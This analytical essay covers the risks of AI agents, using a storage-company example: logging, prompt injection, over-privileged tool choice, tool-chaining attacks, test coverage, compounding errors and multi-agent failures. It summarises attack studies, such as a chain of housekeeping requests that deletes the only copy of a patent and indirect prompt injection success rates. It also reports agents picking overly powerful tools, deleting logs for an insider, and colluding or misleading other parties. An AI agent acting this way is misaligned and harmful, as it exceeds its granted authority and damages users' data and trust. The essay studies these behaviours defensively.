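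After an incident, activity logs help investigators trace it to its cause and to the choices of a particular user. The logs record the agent's inputs and outputs in as much detail as the risk justifies. Some effects appear long after an agent has finished its work, so the logs may have to be kept after the agent stops running.

Developers had adopted little of the proposal on identifiers by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents have stable, published technical details that websites can use to recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify their origin. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

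All of this visibility reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that if people delegate much of their lives to agents, information about the agents becomes almost equivalent to information about the people. The storage agent's log might include the name of a folder on an employee's disciplinary hearing, even if it stores none of the folder's contents. Deployers also see the activity of all their users in one place, which makes surveillance by them or a government easier than if people did the same things themselves.

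Real-time monitoring is less intrusive than logging because the monitor can examine an action without keeping a record of it. Some cloud companies already offer this to business customers for language models. But deleting records makes investigation harder. Chan and colleagues mention a Google provision that kept logs for only 72 hours. If our storage company relied on logs like these and audited once a week, the record of how a fault began would be gone by the time of the audit in 57% of cases.

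Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and limiting who can see it. A regulator might receive statistics by default and have to show a compelling need before it could identify a user. They leave open how much visibility the law should require. Their measures are harder to apply to someone who runs a downloaded model on her own hardware, because no deployer can attach an identifier or keep a log.

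### Whether human employees are just as opaque

One can argue that opacity is a normal feature of delegation and not a special objection to AI agents. Nobody can inspect a filing clerk's brain either, and a clerk who is asked why she put a record in the wrong folder may give a reason that occurred to her only when she was asked. Companies still employ clerks, and they manage the risk with supervision, audits and performance reviews.

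*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents' actions can be in some ways more legible than people's, because developers can design agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically.

An unreadable model isn't enough to make an agent riskier than a person. The main difference is speed. Suppose a clerk files ten records an hour and, at a random point in a 40-hour week, starts getting 5% of them wrong. A weekly audit finds the fault after 20 working hours on average, when she has misfiled ten records. An agent with the same error rate that files 1,000 records an hour, day and night, will have run for 84 hours on average before the audit and misfiled 4,200.

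The agent has also done far more work, and it makes mistakes at the same rate as the clerk. So the problem is partly the weekly audit, which the company designed for a clerk who files 400 records a week, while the agent files that many in 24 minutes. If the company audited after every 400 records, the agent would misfile no more between audits than the clerk does. But no human auditor could keep up, so the company would have to automate most of the checking, and it would then depend on another system that it may not fully understand.

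In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) accepts that organisations already run secure systems that nobody fully understands, but argues that delegating interpretation to software differs from distributing knowledge among people. When software reads, writes, explains and authorises actions that affect security, partial understanding spreads faster and comes with the power to act. If a clerk explains a rule wrongly, a colleague can question the explanation before acting on it, whereas an agent that misunderstands the rule may write the explanation and approve a deletion within the same minute.

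Agents are also more likely than people to make the same mistake at the same time. If two people independently check a record and each misses 10% of errors, only 1% get past both, but if two agents miss exactly the same errors, 10% get through. Real agents probably fall between these cases, but nearly all of the 30 in the index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. People who had the same training can share blind spots too, though rarely across thousands of companies at once. Staufer and colleagues see one advantage in this concentration because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. An evaluator who finds a weakness in one of them has probably found it in many products.

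## Open-endedness: what follows when an agent chooses its own tools

People can check an agent's work more easily if they know in advance what it might do. A nightly script that empties one folder of temporary files can delete an important file only if somebody put it in that folder. The storage agent can use any of its 20 tools at each step, so it could lose the same file by deleting it, overwriting it or asking another agent to tidy up.

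This freedom to choose, or open-endedness, differs from having an underspecified goal, which some other schemes treat as a separate property. "Spend less on storage" is a vague goal, but the company could give it to a program that can only move old files to a cheaper storage class. "Delete the folder called temp" is an exact goal, but an agent might do it with a file tool, by running code or through another agent.

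Researchers also use "open-ended" in a different sense. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products is ℓ(*t*, *T*). The system is novel if, for any fixed *t*, every product *T* has a later one *T*′ that is harder to predict, that is, E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. It is learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given product easier to predict.

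A television showing random noise fails this test because an observer who has learned the pattern of the noise finds nothing new in it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, passes because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. But AlphaGo could only place stones on a board, so it had almost no open-endedness in IBM's sense. The storage agent is open-ended in IBM's sense because it chooses freely among its tools, but it would probably fail this test, since an engineer who watched it for a few months would probably stop being surprised.

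### The wrong tool or the wrong details

The simplest way for an agent that chooses its own tools to cause harm is to make a mistaken tool call. If the company wants to delete `archive/2019/temp` and the agent writes `archive/2019`, the delete tool works as its developer intended and deletes the whole year's records.

One common error is to choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this error in 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more privilege than necessary, such as access to a whole workspace when the user had asked about one calendar. The researchers made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted an error whenever the agent used a higher-privilege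 tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Of GPT-5.2's 53 such errors, only five occurred on its first choice of tool, while 13 came after it had tried one lesser tool and 35 after it had tried two. If the tools had always worked, its error rate would therefore have been about 1% instead of nearly 10%.

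Yang and colleagues count the switch to a stronger tool after two failures as an error because the faults had nothing to do with privilege and another adequate tool was still untried. One could argue that the switch is reasonable, as an employee might call an administrator when the ordinary search keeps breaking. Their judgment seems right for a tool that bypasses an approval step, but rather strict for one that only reads a few more files.

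Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing more powerful tools than it needs. After such training, the harm score of the small model Ministral-8B fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool helped at first, but helped less once tool calls began to fail. Training models specifically on tool choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

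MCP already lets a server attach hints about a tool's effects, which might help an agent choose between tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports finding no earlier evaluation of whether agents use these hints.

### Safe tools in an unsafe order

An agent can also do harm by combining tools that are each safe by themselves. If it has one tool that reads files and another that makes web requests, it can read a private file and post it to a stranger's website, which neither tool could do alone. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, cites a case in which such a pair leaked private data from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A company that approves the storage agent's 20 tools one at a time doesn't review the 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that they form.

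*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of requests that destroys a patent application. The user asks the agent to compress the document to save space, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out all compressed archives as clutter. Each request sounds like housekeeping, but the last one deletes the only remaining copy.

The researchers generated 483 cases of this kind and tested them on eight agents. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, but the attacker had large advantages. The attacker was the agent's own user, knew all its tools and data, and supplied a ready-made history in which the agent had already taken the earlier steps. The attacker then had up to three turns to get the agent to take the final step. Attackers without this knowledge did substantially worse, so the average is a poor guide to how often such attacks would work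 on an agent in use. The more durable finding is that checking calls one at a time misses the harm. Even a prompt telling the agent to weigh harms and benefits before each call cut the success rate by at most 28.8 percentage points, and the benefit shrank when the attacker adapted.

The same loss could happen without an attacker, through a series of individually reasonable requests. On Monday, one employee might ask the storage agent to compress old documents. On Wednesday, another might ask it to remove duplicates, and on Friday, a third might ask it to clear archives.

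### Text that an attacker controls

An agent that chooses its own sources will sooner or later read something written by a person who wants to harm its user. IBM describes a trust boundary as the line where the level of trust changes, such as between a company's staff and strangers who send it email. Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart at this line, so a program that displays an email doesn't carry out what the email says. A language model receives its user's request and the email together as text, so it may follow instructions in the email, which is called prompt injection. Developers train models to obey only the request, which makes prompt injection rarer but doesn't rule it out.

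Open-endedness increases the risk in two ways. As Stein points out, an agent that browses the open web is more likely to come across a planted instruction, and it can act on that instruction only if it has a tool to do so.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. A successful attack had to make the agent perform a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

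Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have, so Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound. But the requirement to hide the attack from the user lowered the rates, and someone who wants to steal a file may not care whether the user finds out later. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of these counted as failures only because its answer revealed the attack.

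A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures from November 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The gap suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others, so an attacker probably gains more by looking for an easier target than by retrying the same one.

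Newer models resist the standard attacks almost completely, but they do less well when the attacker's goal is close to the user's. Many tests give the attacker a fixed goal that has little to do with the task, such as sending money to a stranger during a search for a hotel. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares these goals with "near-target" ones. A near-target attack on the storage agent might make it archive May's invoices when the user asked for March's. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks, for attacks meant to make the result wrong.

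| Model | Fixed goal, one attempt | Near-target goal, one attempt | Near-target goal, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

Near-target attacks aimed at a harmful result succeeded less often, between 1.4% and 5.7% of the time on the first attempt against these models. A wrong result is often less serious than a theft but harder to notice. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that tests built on fixed templates create a "false sense of security", because a defence can pass them by refusing crudely.

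A vague request makes injection easier as well. *AutoDojo* (2026) groups simulated banking tasks by how much the user left to the agent. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without any defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user left the choice of action open, 23.2% of cases in a middle group and 13.9% of cases where the user specified everything. The groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the order was broadly the same in other kinds of task. An agent told to "do what the letter asks" probably has trouble telling which sentences in the letter it should ignore.

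### More sequences than anyone can test

A careful company would want to test the storage agent before relying on it. If each job takes ten steps and the agent can call any of 20 tools at each step, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences of tool calls. Running 10,000 different tests would cover about one in a billion of them.

This calculation overstates the difficulty of testing, because real sequences are far from equally likely. After listing a folder, the storage agent will often open a file in it and will hardly ever send an email. *AutoTool* (2025) found that in ToolBench, a large collection of recorded agent runs, knowing which tool an agent had just used removed nearly 66% of the uncertainty (entropy) about the next one. If the same held for our 20 tools, and the agent used all of them equally often overall, each later step would be like a choice among about 2.8 equally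 likely tools. Ten steps would then give roughly 190,000 typical sequences instead of 10¹³, and 10,000 tests could cover about 5% of them.

Other counts show that agents use a narrow range of tools and tool sequences. *SkillGraph* (2026) found that 49,831 successful ToolBench runs used 4,988 of about 16,000 available tools. Of the nearly 25 million possible steps from one of those 4,988 tools to another, only 39,034 occurred. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) reports that 20 tools accounted for 99.3% of 173,846 calls by an agent that answers questions about long videos.

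Testing the common paths thoroughly therefore catches most of the faults that users would meet in ordinary use. But if 0.7% of calls go to rarely used tools, and calls are independent, about 7% of ten-step jobs include at least one such call. The count of successful runs also leaves out failed runs, where dangerous sequences may be most common. Finally, an attacker can steer the agent onto an unusual path that no tester thought worth trying.

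Testers can partly address this by covering short sequences of calls instead of whole jobs. There are 8,000 ways to call three tools in a row, and a ten-step run contains eight such triples, so 1,000 well-designed runs could in principle cover them all. Covering every sequence of four would take nearly 23,000 runs. The harmful chains that Li and colleagues generated had between two and six calls, so tests of short sequences would include many of the shorter chains but miss most of the longer ones. They would also miss chains in which harmless calls come between the calls that together cause harm.

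All these counts are based only on the names of the tools, not on what each call does. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that the tests have used at least once, and notes that one trivial use counts as much as many varied ones. A company could reach 100% with 20 simple calls.

Developers test agents much less thoroughly than they could. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how real agent projects test the points where the surrounding software decides what to do with a model's output. For decisions about tool calls, the tests tried every outcome at only 63 of 165 points (38%) and none at 64. There is also no agreed standard for when to stop testing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the definition of adequate coverage an open problem, and in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), generating more tests kept revealing new unsafe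 patterns of tool calls.

### What 177,000 published tools reveal

How much harm an agent's bad choice can do depends on which tools people let it choose from. Stein's collection of MCP tools, which also supplied the earlier figures on action tools, is the broadest evidence on this. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a kind of public bookmark, and added servers from a registry called Smithery. Stein then removed duplicates and used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers.

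The same model sorted the tools into those that perceive, reason or act. As a check, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. That agreement is high enough to estimate broad shares, but a difference of a few percentage points could come from misclassification.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
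|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Most published tools only read or analyse, but most downloads are of tools that can change something. Their share of downloads rose largely because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These make up 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads. Stein also found 1,578 servers that could make payments in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025.

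Neither the number of published tools nor the number of downloads measures what agents do. Many published tools have few users or none, so the growth from about 4,900 to 177,000 tools in just over a year doesn't mean that a typical agent's action space grew 36-fold. Downloads are closer to use, but people download a whole server rather than a single tool, and Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that read files and one that deletes them, and 100 people install it but never delete anything, this method still counts 100 uses of an action tool.

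The download figures also cover only 24% of the tools. They leave out private tools and remote servers, and they may mostly reflect developers' experiments. The exact level is much less certain than the trend towards action, which is probably real because it is large and was even steeper among tools from registered companies, where the share rose from 21% to 71%.

### Giving an agent only the tools it needs

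Security engineers have long limited excessive power through the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the authority its job requires. Agents seldom follow it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and relates the danger to the "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider is an example.

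*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five places to apply the principle. For the storage agent, the company could hide the email tools during a clean-up job and block deletions during a step that only needs to list folders. It could also confine the delete tool to one folder and remove employees' names from results before the model sees them. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the company could prevent it from granting more authority than that part requires.

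Removing tools works whatever the model decides. Without a tool for web requests or any other way to send data out, the agent can't post a private file to a stranger's website, however persuasive the planted instruction is. A shorter list of tools also makes testing more feasible. With three tools there are 59,049 possible ten-step sequences, and 10,000 tests could cover 17% of them.

But a shorter list of tools does little against near-target attacks. An agent that cleans up storage needs a delete tool, and an attacker can use that same tool to make it delete the wrong folder. Only limiting which folders the tool can reach would help, and somebody has to know the right folders in advance. Software can try to work out the limits from the user's request, but the request may be ambiguous, or may have been manipulated to cover more than the user intended.

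The remedy also makes agents less useful, and researchers have measured this loss less well than they have measured attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. Even a control that wrongly blocks only 2% of calls will interrupt about 18% of ten-step jobs. Removing rarely used tools can also make an agent less useful. In the video agent, some of the rarely called specialist tools proved valuable for the questions that needed them.

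Filtering what an agent reads is an alternative to taking tools away, but it too can make the agent less useful. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and new attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded 8.2% of the time. For most companies, that protection would not justify losing more than a third of the agent's useful work.

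Least privilege is hardest to apply to the general-purpose tools that account for nearly half of the downloads. A company can restrict a delete tool to one folder, but a browser uses the same function to download a needed file or a malicious program. Stein suggests that future systems could set permissions according to the context of each call, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers. But if the agent asks for approval too often, reviewing its requests takes up part of the time the agent was meant to save.

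## Complexity: how errors compound and spread

Complexity comes from the number of steps, components and agents, and from how much they depend on one another. Long jobs remain a risk even if a company cuts the storage agent's tools from 20 to three. Suppose the agent must move 100 folders to a new provider, one after another, and each move relies on the earlier ones. The agent may be good at every step and still usually fail to finish the job.

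### The chance of a perfect job

The simplest model assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that errors at different steps are independent, and that nobody can repair an error. The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

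By the same formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 69-step job half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step job half the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step lets the agent complete jobs ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in how much work a model can do.

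The formula gives the chance of finishing a job with no errors, which a company doesn't always need. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes one error per 100 steps on average. One error in filing 100 unrelated records still leaves 99 in the right place, but one error in moving a database whose parts must fit together may make the whole copy useless.

An agent that can correct its own errors is much more likely to finish a long task. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of them, the share of steps that leave a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many errors in the first place would have the same effect.

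Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long task to carry out, along with the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when their input contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models were also prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were much less so. Suppose the storage agent's error rate is 1% until its first mistake and 5% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, but the average number of errors rises from one to about 2.5.

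### The half-life model

Few tasks come divided into equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord replaced steps with time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where *H* is the length of task the agent completes half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

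Ord tested the model on data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, then has an agent attempt each task several times. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

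If the half-life model is right, an agent with a half-life of *H* completes 80% of tasks of length *H* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32 *H*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose *H* was 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data are.

Claude Mythos Preview fits less well. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours in May 2026 gives a predicted 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reproduces METR's chart of 80% horizons. The chart includes this model, but its scale ends at four hours, so the prediction appears to be at least an hour too long.

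METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), and an agent that completes most of them fails too few to show where its curve crosses 50%. But this uncertainty doesn't easily explain the half-life model's poor fit. For the model to match an 80% horizon of four hours, the true *H* would have to be about 12 hours, well below METR's lower bound.

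METR has since added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This horizon figure is second-hand, and there is no 80% value to compare it with.

OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough check of the half-life model on longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. The model predicts 0.46², or 21%, for the longer tasks. In March the estimates were 23% and 13%, and the model's prediction for the longer tasks was 5%. However, OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and may hand over a long task only when it looks manageable.

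So agents seem to do worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The curve can be written as S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k), which is the half-life model when *k* = 1. When *k* is below 1, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

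METR itself fits a third curve, the log-logistic, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/*H*)^β). METR's published 80% horizons come from this curve, so they depend partly on its shape. The next table shows what each curve implies for an agent with an *H* of 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life (k = 1) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic (β = 1) | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

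A company that lets an agent delete files probably cares more about the last column than about *H*. Ord calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain", because the log-logistic and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's estimates from the two differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

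### Why long tasks don't fail at a constant rate

One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. Over the whole set, the agent's 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of 0.32, even though the chance of failure per minute is constant within every task. The hard tasks lower the success rate early, and most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

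METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all end the same way on only 3% of tasks. OpenAI's figures also vary more by type of work than by length, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models.

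People's results could also reflect recovery from mistakes. Ord notes that people had about a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours and were still above 20% at 12 hours. He gives the half-life prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight times as long, so the prediction should be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. The gap between people's results and the prediction is therefore much larger than he states. People may be better at going back to fix a mistake, although a group that mixes strong and weak workers would produce a similar curve.

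If errors lead to more errors, the chance of failure should instead rise during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's can't show whether this happens, since tasks of unequal difficulty can hide a rising failure rate. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If every task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs both succeed at length *t* equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2*t*. The horizon for two successes should then be exactly half the ordinary horizon. A falling failure rate would make it less than half, and a rising rate more than half.

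For leading models in METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate of the two-run horizon is about 70% of the ordinary one. This suggests that the failure rate rises within a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded in 2026. In the main analysis, nine of ten leading models had confidence intervals that included only rising rates. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten had such an interval. Faults shared between runs, such as a server problem, would also produce false signs of a rising rate.

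So differences in task difficulty probably explain much of the gap, but nobody has yet shown whether failure becomes more or less likely as a given task goes on. To test this, Zhao suggests having agents attempt the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't allow.

METR's tasks also differ from the storage agent's work in ways that affect how errors compound. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, including that very few of the tasks are punishing and none involves other agents. An agent that writes faulty code in a test can usually run it, see the error and try again. The storage agent may not get a second try after a deletion, and it may have acted on another agent's mistake.

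### Accidents in which every part works

A system can fail without a mistake by any single component. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, that two features together make serious accidents inevitable in some technologies. Interactive complexity means that components affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with no slack for anyone to step in. Perrow classed nuclear power plants as both complex and tightly coupled, dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and universities as complex but loosely coupled.

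Suppose the storage agent moved the payroll folder last week, and the move started a new, empty access log. The second agent correctly reports "no recent activity" in the log, and the storage agent mistakenly deletes the folder by following its rule for unused folders. An engineer who tested either agent alone would find nothing wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

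This exchange is tightly coupled if the deletion follows the reply within a second. Waiting a week before each deletion wouldn't make the problem with the log any easier to foresee, but it would give the payroll manager time to object. Loosening the coupling is usually easier than finding every odd interaction in advance.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow that such accidents are inevitable. They studied organisations that run complex and tightly coupled technology with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let people close to the work make decisions. For example, even a junior sailor can stop operations on a carrier's flight deck. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*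 (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and sided mostly with Perrow.

Our storage company could copy some of the practices the Berkeley group described. It could let any employee stop a deletion, and investigate deletions stopped just in time as carefully as those that went through. Training is harder to copy, because a deck crew practises together for months on equipment that changes slowly, while a company may replace the model inside its agent several times a year. An employee who looks at the agent's work once a month also won't learn to sense when something is wrong.

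### How teams of agents fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of how teams of language-model agents fail. It is based on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such teams, and it has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. For example, an agent repeating a step it has already done belongs to the first group, and an agent restarting a conversation and losing what the others had agreed belongs to the second.

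Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't remove all these failures. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they compare agent teams with organisations of capable people that fail because of a flawed structure. The comparison is reasonable for failures of checking and handover. But a list of failure modes can't show how often a team fails where a single agent would have succeeded. A language model also labelled the traces, so the reported frequency of each mode depends on how accurate those labels were.

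*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) directly compared single agents with several kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step gathers their results. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and sees the results. The study reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the difference. If each of *n* agents fails at its part with probability *p*, and any one failure spoils the result, an independent team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten agents that each fail 1% of the time would together fail 9.6% of the time. A coordinator lowers this rate by catching some of the errors. It would have to catch roughly 74% of them to cut amplification from 17.2 to 4.4, and the ten agents' failure rate would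 then fall to about 2.6%.

But the model doesn't explain the size of Kim and colleagues' figures. Under its assumptions, a team can't amplify errors by more than the number of its parts, so a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 parts. Kim and colleagues also found that independent teams' rate of factual errors was only 4.6% worse than a single agent's, so the factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that such teams get 17 times as many facts wrong. The advantage of having a coordinator is easier to believe than either amplification factor.

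Larger teams helped only up to a point. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined. A single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent did better than a single 2.0 Flash agent, but its decentralised teams, in which agents debate and vote, peaked at a smaller size. Both models are now old, so the existence of a peak matters more than the exact numbers. The best mix of models also varied by developer. With Anthropic's models, a weaker coordinator in charge of stronger agents scored 0.42 on a web research test, compared with 0.32 for a team of only strong models. The same kind of mixing made OpenAI's and Google's teams worse.

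### Agents with different goals and owners

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of interacting agents according to whether the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. For example, two agents that find two copies of a file might each delete the copy the other meant to keep.

Conflict arises when agents have different goals. If the storage agent deletes extra copies to save money and a backup agent recreates them to keep data safe, the two could keep undoing each other's work, and the company would pay for every copy. Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. Hammond and colleagues use the German petrol market, where software sets many stations' prices, as a case study. Pricing programs can settle on high prices without being told to, if each one learns that a price cut soon leads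 its rival to cut prices too.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, including network effects, unequal information and selection pressures. These are risk sources in ISO's sense, while miscoordination, conflict and collusion are closer to risk events. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a distinction much like IBM's between amplified and new risks. A company can review its old tests to look for familiar failures that become more common when agents interact, but it has to run the agents together to find failures that no agent has by itself.

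All this is harder when agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its list of failures with MAST, which came from teams that share a workspace and a coordinator. Some failures occur only when agents keep information private or answer to different people. For example, if the storage agent asks the provider's sales agent for the cheapest plan, the sales agent might serve its owner by leaving out a plan that earns the provider little, which misleads the company. But three of MAST's failure modes, including lost conversation history, disappear when each agent keeps its own records.

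Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia organise their August 2026 report around who can do something about a failure. They distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs | Storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | The company's own agent checks which folders are in use |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | The provider's agent offers plans in a marketplace |
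| Open | No central authority | An unknown agent on the internet offers to convert old files |

In the singular tier, the company can read both agents' traces, change their permissions and switch them off. An organisation can still lose control of its own agents, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In the federated tier, the company can switch off only its own agent and must rely on the marketplace's rules for the rest. In the open tier, it may not be able to find out who runs the other agent. Risks from one tier carry over to the next, where the company has less control.

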